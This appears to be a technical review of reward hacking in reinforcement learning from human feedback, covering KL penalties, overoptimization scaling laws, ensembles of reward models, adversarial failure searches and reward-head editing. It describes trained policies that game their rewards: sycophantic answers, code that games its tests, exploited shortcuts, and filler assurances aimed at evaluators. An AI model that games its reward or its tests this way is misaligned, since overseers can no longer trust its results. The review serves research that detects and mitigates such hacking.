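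Supervised fine-tuning has no such protection because the policy copies the demonstrator who wrote the examples. Here the demonstrator knew the right class but ignored the nuisance variable when choosing between that class's two tokens. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at β = 1 reached almost the same reward (0.693 and 0.691), but the nuisance variable kept only 15% of its effect on the token choice under fine-tuning and all of it under reinforcement learning.

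Li and colleagues repeated the unpenalized runs with eight random seeds for each combination of pretrained model, class and training method. In 17 of the 18 combinations, all eight seeds collapsed onto the same token. That token was the one the pretrained model had preferred on average in only five of nine cases. In the earlier example with a separate logit for each response, the more common of two tied responses won, but in these transformers the shared parameters determined which token won. A developer therefore can't predict the direction of drift from the starting frequencies alone.

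The information inside the network was much more durable than the behavior. Li and colleagues erased some of it only by combining strong weight decay with ten times as much training, and they erased only nuisance information that didn't help predict the next token. But decodable information can be slow to bring back into use. A new linear readout needed 154 to 244 steps to recover the nuisance variable from the pretrained network and 233 to 432 after training with the penalty. After training without it, the readout needed at least 943 steps, and sometimes more than the 2,000 allowed.

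Li and colleagues report that most current recipes set β to 0, whereas earlier ones used 0.04 or 0.001. These recipes are for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, so they don't show what developers do when they train against a learned reward model. The concern still applies, since a program that checks only the final answer ignores everything else in the response. The threshold doesn't transfer directly, because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

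### Real language models reach the optimum slowly

Li and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models read a stream of six letters from the same kind of process, and GRPO rewarded only the class of the next letter. Without a penalty, the policies strengthened their existing preferences but didn't collapse onto one letter per class. The log-odds of these preferences became ten to twenty times as large. A tenfold increase turns a 60% preference into one of about 98%.

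This kind of drift improves accuracy if the preferred response is right, but nearly eliminates the right answer if that response is wrong. Li and colleagues don't know why the small transformers and the language models moved in opposite directions.

With β at 0.3 or more, the log-odds returned almost to their original values within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04 they first grew six- to ninefold, and in the one run the researchers continued, they took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return. Without a penalty, the reward leveled off after roughly 300 steps. A developer who stopped a run with β = 0.04 at that point could end up with a policy that is far from the optimum and has badly distorted ignored preferences, even though the penalty would eventually have restored them. The experiments use synthetic streams, and nobody has measured this effect on ordinary tasks.

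### Overoptimization with and without a penalty

The penalty looks worse in experiments on true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic ones in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

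With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N selection, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has disappeared at d = a/b, which corresponds to four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

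Runs with different KL penalties had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

This doesn't contradict the equal-reward identity. A single gold score can't be used to check whether tied responses kept their odds, because it combines losses from drift with losses from everything else. Gao and colleagues also note that a policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. A developer who monitors the divergence therefore can't tell how much of it comes from changes in ignored features.

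More preference data increases the gain achievable through optimization, but only slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that this gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and comparisons give information only about the responses they include. The logarithm arises because the best of n such responses is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

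Increasing the number of comparisons M from 10,000 to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so the useful KL divergence grows by half and the gain by about 22%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model with an R² of 97% to 99%. But the gold model also supplied the labels, so these experiments can't measure damage to a feature that the labels ignore.

### When a small KL divergence allows an enormous reward

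Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

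The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of responses with a reward above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly (c/t)·log(1/q), where q is the probability of such responses under the reference policy. With heavy tails, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and take c = 10 and t = 10,000. The new policy produces an extreme response once in a thousand times, compared with once in a trillion for the reference policy. Its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would produce a divergence of about 50,000 nats.

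Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic because the reward can grow without limit while true value stays the same. For ignored features, the near-zero divergence is reassuring because 99.9% of responses in the example come from almost the same distribution as before. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K changes the probability of any event by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 can't change the share of correct answers by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, about the divergence that best-of-20 sampling produces, the bound is 100 points and no longer limits the change.

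The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward but diverge from the reference policy by 13 nats. A stronger search might find more extreme sequences.

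A further theorem guarantees that true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if true value is unbounded, both it and the error have light tails, and the two are independent. A reward model that ignores something valuable violates the independence assumption. In the polish example, the true value is 2c + p and the reward is p, so the error is −2c. Correctness appears in both the error and the true value, so the two can't be independent if correctness varies. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this general kind is why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though open reward models have light tails.

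### What the growing gap measures

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula for how much true reward a policy loses when it is trained on a proxy. The optimal policy for the proxy equals the optimal policy for the true reward, reweighted by exp(N/β), where N is the proxy's error on each response and β is the strength of the penalty. A response that the proxy overrates by one point gets a relative weight of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. They conclude that the loss grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

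The gap in true reward need not grow exponentially, even though the weights do. If correctness and polish are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the ideal policy gains 5/β in true reward and the policy trained for polish gains 1/β. The gap is 4/β, which only doubles when β is halved. Here the gap consists entirely of correctness that the policy trained for polish failed to gain, since its average correctness never falls below the starting level. The formula therefore measures how much less true reward a policy gains from a blind reward model than from a perfect one, not whether the ignored feature gets worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on reward hacking.

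### Can the penalty itself remove a feature?

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) attribute a loss of emotional tone to the KL penalty. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and measured how much sentiment scores varied across the summaries. Low variance means most summaries sound neutral.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance |
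|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |

Three annotators who rated 50 pairs also found the PPO summaries more neutral, so the loss seems real, but the explanation is doubtful. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, so a stronger penalty should keep the summaries closer to its variance of 0.210. At the exact optimum, a large enough β reproduces the reference policy, including its sentiment. The table shows the opposite trend, which the stated objective can't sustain as β keeps increasing, so something else about the training runs may be responsible. Runs with no penalty and with a very large one would help test this, but Krasitskii and colleagues report neither.

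Their main evidence is a breakdown of the training gradient. On emotional words, 82% of the KL term's attribution is negative, compared with 58% for the reward model and 75% for PPO's clipping, which limits the size of updates. Each percentage is a share of that component's own attribution, so the figures don't measure how much of the total loss of sentiment each component caused.

Weakening the penalty on emotional words by 30% raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, which fits the trend in the table but doesn't explain it. Krasitskii and colleagues didn't test how their reward model scores sentiment. If it prefers neutral summaries, it penalizes emotional language rather than ignoring it.

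### Restricting updates to trusted directions

A KL penalty treats all changes in probability alike, whichever feature they affect. An alternative is to allow only certain kinds of change. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train the policy briefly on clean supervised examples. They decompose the resulting change in each weight matrix into its singular directions and keep the strongest K on the output side. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient G with

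UΛUᵀG,

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ gives more weight to the stronger ones. The update can't change a matrix's output in any other direction.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and mathematics problems that contained an exploitable shortcut. A policy that used the shortcut earned the reward without solving the problem, so the reward did not depend on whether the policy could still solve problems. The table shows the true reward on problems without the shortcut.

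| Method | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All the runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the ordinary policy still lost the ability entirely. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of shortcut.

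Projection could protect a feature that the reward model confidently ignores, because the trusted directions come from the clean examples, not the reward model. But this works only if damaging the feature requires changes outside those directions. Projection also treats a step and its reverse the same way, so a policy could still undo what it learned from the clean examples. And if the clean examples don't depend on the feature, there is no reason to expect that changes along the trusted directions will leave it intact.

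### Reweighting by the robustness of the sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that the policy gradient pushes up responses with above-average reward and pushes down the rest. A response's advantage A is its reward minus the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If the reward model gets the sign of A wrong, the update goes the wrong way. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the reward head w would have to move to flip that sign:

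Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the response's hidden state and h̄ the group's average. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. If Δ is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses.

Since A = w·(h − h̄), the distance Δ equals the length of w times the absolute cosine between w and h − h̄. Δ is small when a response differs from its group mostly in ways the head ignores. The method therefore responds to blind directions, as long as the hidden state encodes the ignored feature.

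However, SignCert-PO can't distinguish improvement from harm along a blind direction. Let the hidden state be (c, p), for correctness and polish, and let the head be (0, 1), so that the reward depends only on polish. With ε = 0.3, a response that is one unit more polished than its group and equally correct has Δ = 1 and a multiplier of 0.7. The multiplier falls to 0.33 if the response is also two units less correct, which usefully weakens the push toward polished errors, but it falls by the same amount if the response is two units more correct. SignCert-PO would therefore slow changes in correctness in both directions, and it would do nothing for a feature that is missing from the hidden state.

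In tests judged by a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat human-written summaries 60% of the time with SignCert-PO, 21% with the ordinary method (a GRPO variant) and 47% with AdvPO, the method that uses the coverage of the preference data. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SignCert-PO did no better than the ordinary method (66.0% versus 66.9%). At β = 0.001, SignCert-PO didn't keep the gold reward from collapsing, so it complements the KL penalty but doesn't replace it. The preference labels came from the same gold model, so a feature that the labels ignored wouldn't have affected the judge's scores either.

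### Trust regions shaped by uncertainty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, ask how to limit policy changes to minimize the risk that the trained policy is worse than the reference policy. They treat the observed rewards as the true rewards plus normally distributed noise with covariance matrix Σ. For a change d in the policy's probabilities, the noise in the estimated improvement has variance dᵀΣd. They prove that, for small enough updates, limiting this variance gives the lowest risk of any limit of the same quadratic form. This limit allows larger policy changes where the rewards are less noisy.

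The practical version, RAPO, keeps the usual KL limit but changes the reward. It subtracts a baseline from each reward, then divides by the variance σ² of the scores that an ensemble of reward models gives to the response. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the risk of ending up below the reference policy was 5% to 7% for RAPO and 28% to 64% for ordinary PPO, depending on how far the policy could move. With a smaller Pythia policy, the two methods had almost equal risks under a tight limit, but under the loosest limit the risk was 25% for RAPO and 38% for PPO.

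If every reward model in the ensemble ignores a feature and their scores agree closely, RAPO does not protect that feature and can make the problem worse. Suppose two responses both score one point above the baseline, but the variance across the reward models is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. RAPO gives them scores of 0.25 and 4. If the second is a polished answer with a wrong date, and none of the models detects wrong dates, RAPO gives it 16 times the weight of the first. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the noise averages to zero around the true reward, and a blind spot shared by every model is a bias that averaging does not remove.

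## Ensembles of reward models as detector and as remedy

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. It can detect errors, because a wide spread among the scores (ensemble disagreement) means that some members must be wrong. Developers can also use it as a remedy by combining the scores into a single reward that is harder to exploit than any one member's. Both uses depend on the members making different mistakes.

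### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

The least compute-intensive way to get different ensemble members is to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The seed changed only the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. Developers can also give each member a different part of the preference data, or train small adapters on one shared network instead of full copies. Repeating the pretraining as well takes the most compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this with five pretraining seeds in *Helping or Herding*.

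There are three common ways to combine the scores:

- The mean treats all members equally, so one member that greatly overrates a response can still raise its reward.
- The minimum, or worst-case rule, lets any member veto a response.
- The mean minus a multiple of the spread penalizes responses on which the members disagree. Some versions subtract the variance, others the standard deviation.

The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores is harmless for a single reward model, but it causes problems when an ensemble takes the minimum of its members' scores. Suppose member A scores two responses to the same prompt at 1 and 3, while member B scores them at 12 and 10. The minimum is A's score for both responses, so B has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which centers every member's scores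 near zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because the constants shift it equally for all responses to a prompt.

Scoring with five members takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one. WARM avoids this by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models into a single network. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead trains several copies of the feed-forward layers inside one model and then merges them. Averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the members' scores if they differ only in their linear heads, and an approximation of it for full networks. Both methods produce one score per response, so the merged model still works as a remedy but no longer shows the disagreement between members that can help detect blind directions.

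### What disagreement exposes and what it hides

Suppose five linear heads read the same hidden state, and no pair of responses in the preference data differs along a direction v. Each head then keeps its initial weight along v. Say these weights are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6, a typical draw from a distribution with standard deviation 0.5. Some pairs did differ in correctness, but the raters ignored it, so all five heads give it zero weight. The true value is 2c + p, as before, where c is correctness and p is polish. The table shows how the scores change if a policy moves a response 4 units along v or makes it 4 units less correct.

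| | 4 units along the untested direction | 4 units less correct |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 3.6, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8, −2.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0 |
| Minimum | −2.4 | 0 |
| Mean minus spread | −1.6 | 0 |
| True value | Unknown | −8 |

Disagreement between the heads reveals the first change but not the second. A policy trained against the first head alone would gain 3.6 points by moving along v, whereas the minimum and the mean minus spread both discourage that move. They also discourage moving the other way, so they hold an untested feature roughly in place whether changing it would help or harm. All five heads score the change in correctness at zero, so no way of combining their scores can hold correctness in place.

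Even the first result depends on the leftover weights being large and differing between members. If weight decay or a small initialization leaves them with a standard deviation of 0.02, the spread falls to about 0.08, although the data are no more informative than before. If every head starts from zero, the spread in the untested direction is zero, just as it is in the ignored one.

More data makes tested but ignored features harder to detect this way. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs in which raters never checked dates, the standard error of the weight was about 0.02. If five heads were trained on separate samples of that size, their scores would differ by about 0.08 on a response displaced 4 units, and larger samples would make the difference smaller.

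### Shared bias and individual variance

The same point can be made in general. For a given response, write member j's error as B + uⱼ, where B is the average error over all the training runs that could have produced a member, and uⱼ is that member's own deviation, with variance s². If the deviations are independent, an ensemble of J members has

- expected squared error of the mean: B² + s²/J,
- expected squared spread: s²(J − 1)/J.

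Adding members shrinks s²/J but leaves B² as it is, and B doesn't appear in the spread at all.

Averaging many heads therefore removes the random leftover weight along an untested direction v, which might have had the wrong sign, but leaves a reward that is blind to v. Suppose that the true weight along v is 1 and the leftover weights average zero over many training runs. For a displacement of 4 units, B is then −4 and s² is 4. A single head has an expected squared error of 20, the mean of five has 16.8, and the mean of infinitely many has 16. Only the spread among the heads still indicates the problem, and a developer who uses the mean alone discards it.

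In Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the analysis concerns errors that vary from response to response. If every member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between members is ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

An ensemble of J members whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. At ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and an ensemble of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.

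Language models used as judges can make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. These figures come from verdicts that are either right or wrong, so they may not apply to reward models that give continuous scores.

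Correlation between members' errors also limits how much an ensemble helps when a policy searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a developer picks the best of K responses by mean score, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most √(2v·log K), apart from any constant for the prompt. The proof takes v as the variance of the mean error and assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. With K = 64 and an error standard deviation of σ = 1, the bound is 2.88 for one reward model. Five members with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5 lower it to 2.23, and infinitely many would lower it only to 2.04. Five members with independent errors would lower it to 1.29.

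No one can determine the size of the shared error from the ensemble's scores alone. Suppose every member's score is r = p, where p is polish. These scores are consistent with a true value of p, which would make the ensemble perfect, but also with a true value of 2c + p, where c is correctness and every member has the error −2c. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same ambiguity exists for any shared error that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Resolving it requires something outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks answers or a rater who verifies facts.

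A stronger judge is a convenient reference for measuring an ensemble's errors, but its own mistakes look exactly like errors shared by every member. If the judge's noise has variance 1 and the members have no shared error, an audit will show a shared error with variance 1. Using two references solves this problem if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The covariance between the errors measured against one and those measured against the other then reflects only the ensemble's errors. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice because they tend to make the same mistakes, which is also why they make a poor ensemble.

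### Large benefits with synthetic labels

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judgment. It had 7 billion parameters, while each member of their main ensemble had 44 million. In some runs they randomly swapped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single member by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Selecting by the minimum of the members' scores, or by their mean with a penalty for variance, showed no overoptimization. Selecting by the mean alone led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

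In PPO training, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered its gold reward. A weaker penalty helps because it lets the policy improve more where the reward model is right.

With noisy labels, the variance among members behaved as a detector should, growing about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean but by only 20% when the reward included a small variance penalty. Four or five members gave most of the benefit, which fits the diminishing returns in the formula above.

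This setup favors ensembles because, as in other gold-model experiments, the judge can't detect damage to a feature that the labels ignore. The random label errors also have no direction that a policy could exploit. The experiments therefore show that ensembles handle errors that arise while fitting a reward model to its labels, but they don't test systematic errors in the labels themselves.

### Human labels and hacks that survive the ensemble

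Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering as a helpful assistant. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained T5 models five times each, which gave 25 reward models. On held-out preference pairs, the models in each set of 25 were about equally accurate. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

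The reward models differed much more once they were used to select summaries. When two of them each chose the best of 16, they picked the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't. In best-of-64 selection, the model that made the choice scored the chosen summary 2.21 points higher than a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. Ensemble members that share a pretraining run therefore share part of their overestimates.

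Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better. The table shows how often a response selected using the mean of the members' scores beat one from the original policy, as judged by T5-XXL, a model with about 11 billion parameters.

| Reward model (3 billion parameters each) | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
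| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

An ensemble's benefit should be compared with that of a single larger reward model. On summaries, five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each reached 85.0%, about the same as one model with 3 billion. On the assistant task, they reached 79.2%, slightly better than the larger model. An ensemble of this kind is therefore roughly as good as a single model of similar total size, and it also provides a spread of scores.

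Reinforcement learning moves the policy further than selection does. The next table gives the T5-XXL model's average reward for summaries after training with a moderate and a weak KL penalty. A lower reward under the weak penalty means the policy has overoptimized.

| Training reward | 220M members, β = 0.03 | 220M members, β = 0.01 | 770M members, β = 0.03 | 770M members, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
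| Single model | −0.46 | −1.78 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Mean, five fine-tuning seeds | −0.46 | −1.31 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Mean, five pretraining seeds | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With 770-million-parameter members, only the ensemble with different pretraining seeds avoided the decline, and with the smallest members, no ensemble did. Even these results may be too optimistic, because the T5-XXL judge was trained on the same preference data as the members. Evaluation with a PaLM 2 model that hadn't been trained on those data showed more reward hacking.

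Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at the trained policies' outputs by hand and found changes that the ensemble had failed to prevent:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post.
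- In a third task, which rewarded summaries of news articles for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers.

The first two are mostly false sensitivity that the members share. The list result alone is weak evidence for that. The 50% figure applies to the ensemble and three of its five members, but if the five leftover weights were random, three or more would favor lists half the time. The stronger evidence is that all the members lengthened the Reddit summaries and removed numbers from the news summaries.

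The loss of numbers from the summaries is closer to a shared blind direction. The reward models for that task were trained to judge whether a source text supports a statement, not whether a summary is specific. Including a number therefore added no reward and risked an error that would lower it, so the policy learned to leave numbers out. Ensembles improved results only slightly on this task, and varying the pretraining seed helped little more than varying the fine-tuning seed.

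Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to distance from the training data. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where they fit the data slightly differently. Far from the data, they can all extrapolate the same mistaken trend. In the example with random leftover weights, by contrast, disagreement grows with distance. The outcome depends on whether the members' weights in that region come from separate initializations or from something they share, such as similar pretraining text.

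### What an unlimited ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem that explains both sets of results. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from the same training process and averages them into Rₙ. Let r̄ be the average reward over all possible training runs. If all rewards are bounded, then as n grows, the true reward of the exact KL-penalized policy for Rₙ approaches that of the policy for r̄. The bound on the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it.

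If the members are unbiased, r̄ equals the true reward and the ensemble approaches the ideal policy. If they share a bias, the ensemble approaches the best policy for the biased reward. For instance, if every training run produces r = p on average, even an infinite ensemble does no better than the single polish-only reward model in the earlier example, which gained 1/β in true value instead of the ideal 5/β.

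The rate is little help in deciding how many members an ensemble needs, because the constant in front of it can be very large. For rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant is about 7.4 at β = 1 and about five billion at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles. The theorem is useful in practice mainly for identifying the limit, which depends on what the training runs have in common.

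### Comparisons from 2026

Beigi and colleagues compared their auditor, which detects exploits from a reward model's hidden states, with an ensemble that averages independently trained reward models. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Ensemble | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
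| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 157 |
| Code that games its tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 40.6 | 18.4 |

The ensemble prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and 61% of the increase in length, but only 31% of the increase in code gaming. It also reduced helpfulness by 12 points, so on the first task its trade-off was similar to that of the KL penalty. The auditor did better on every measure. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles, because Beigi and colleagues used the mean, which ignores disagreement. They don't report results for the minimum or a spread penalty.

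Reward models that differ only in their seeds are not very diverse, so evaluators from different developers should be harder for a policy to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, without using the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" When the model evaluated its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

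Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but it kept rising while accuracy fell. Averaging logarithms is fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The policy probably had to get a high probability of "Yes" from most of the evaluators, and Rentschler and Roberts report that it found templates that did this.

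A small amount of outside information worked better than adding three more evaluators. When the evaluator's instructions included the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This result fits the proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. The experiment doesn't directly test blindness to correctness, because the evaluators were good enough to produce a large improvement first, but correctness no longer had enough influence on the score once the policy had learned to write persuasive text.

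### Searching for disagreement

Disagreement can also guide a search for failures before policy training starts. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to write responses that a target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second model R₂ scores poorly. In their method, Adv-RM, the adversarial policy earns

R₁ − λR₂

whenever R₁ is above the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. They set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from R₂ matters far more than an extra point from R₁. They keep the responses with unusually high disagreement, pair each with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as preferred, and retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset.

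The search found failures in leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model did so for text without punctuation. Human annotators checked about 50 attacks per model and agreed that the response was worse than its alternative in 100% of cases for the Skywork model, 83% for the smaller Nemotron model and 79% for the larger one.

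Adding about 1,000 such pairs over two rounds made later training more stable. Policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the method mainly delayed reward hacking. It took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured when disagreement indicates low quality. Among ordinary responses, its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05, but among responses from the adversarial policy it was −0.70. Large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, while small differences in disagreement are mostly noise. This favors acting only when disagreement is unusually large over penalizing it on every response throughout policy training.

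As a search for blind directions, Adv-RM has the same limitation as Beigi and colleagues' Hacker. If wrong dates change neither R₁'s score nor R₂'s, the adversarial policy gains no reward by producing them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. The automatic labels also risk teaching the reward model R₂'s mistakes during retraining, when R₁ is right about a response and R₂ is wrong.

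### Diversity that could break a shared blind spot

If the labels support giving a feature zero weight, fine-tuning with new seeds can't correct that. Using ensemble members with different pretraining could help if one base model's hidden state contains a feature that another's lacks and the raters rewarded that feature. If the raters ignored it, every member will learn to give it zero weight, whatever its pretraining.

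Training the members on different preference data is more promising. The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the Tulu and Skywork collections missed different errors, so an ensemble of the two should disagree about some responses whose errors one of them misses. Members could also learn from raters who had more time, could run the code, or had the source documents. For mathematics and code, one member could be a program that checks the result.

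How developers combine the scores then matters more than it does when members differ only by seed. Suppose four members score r = p and a fifth scores r = 2c + p. Their mean is p + 0.4c. In the earlier example of a policy dividing its effort between correctness and polish, optimizing this mean gives a true value of 1.67. The true value is 1 when no member rewards correctness and 2.24 at best, so the one member that rewards correctness recovers more than half of the loss.

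The conservative rules lower the score of a less correct response, but they can also lower the score of a more correct one. If a response is 2 units less correct than usual and equally polished, four members leave its score unchanged and the fifth lowers it by 4, so the minimum is −4 and the mean minus one standard deviation is −2.4. If the response is 2 units more correct, the minimum stays at 0, but the mean minus one standard deviation is −0.8. The spread penalty lowers the score because only one member can detect the improvement. A developer could give more weight to the member with the better information, but would have to learn which member that is from outside the ensemble.

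## Editing and retraining the reward model

An ensemble can't protect a feature that affects none of its members' scores, so developers have to change the reward models. Which change helps depends on whether information about the feature is lost in the head, the transformer or the raters' labels.

### Editing the reward head

HARVE, which Liu and colleagues released together with RewardHackBench, changes only the head's weight vector w. For each kind of flaw they want to correct, they take the training pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed answer higher. They average the change in hidden state from the good answer to the flawed one and scale the result to length 1, which gives a hacking direction v. For a single direction, the edited head is

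w − α(w·v)v,

where α is the strength of the edit. With several directions, the method removes the part of w that lies in the subspace they span. The calculation involves no training and needs only about 20 pairs per kind of flaw.

The reward model that scores only polish has hidden state (c, p), for correctness and polish, and head (0, 1). Suppose the flawed answers are less correct but more polished, so that v = (−0.6, 0.8).

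| Strength α | Edited head | Change in score along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | +0.8 |
| 1 | (0.48, 0.36) | 0 |
| 1.25 | (0.6, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| 2.5 | (1.2, −0.6) | −1.2 |

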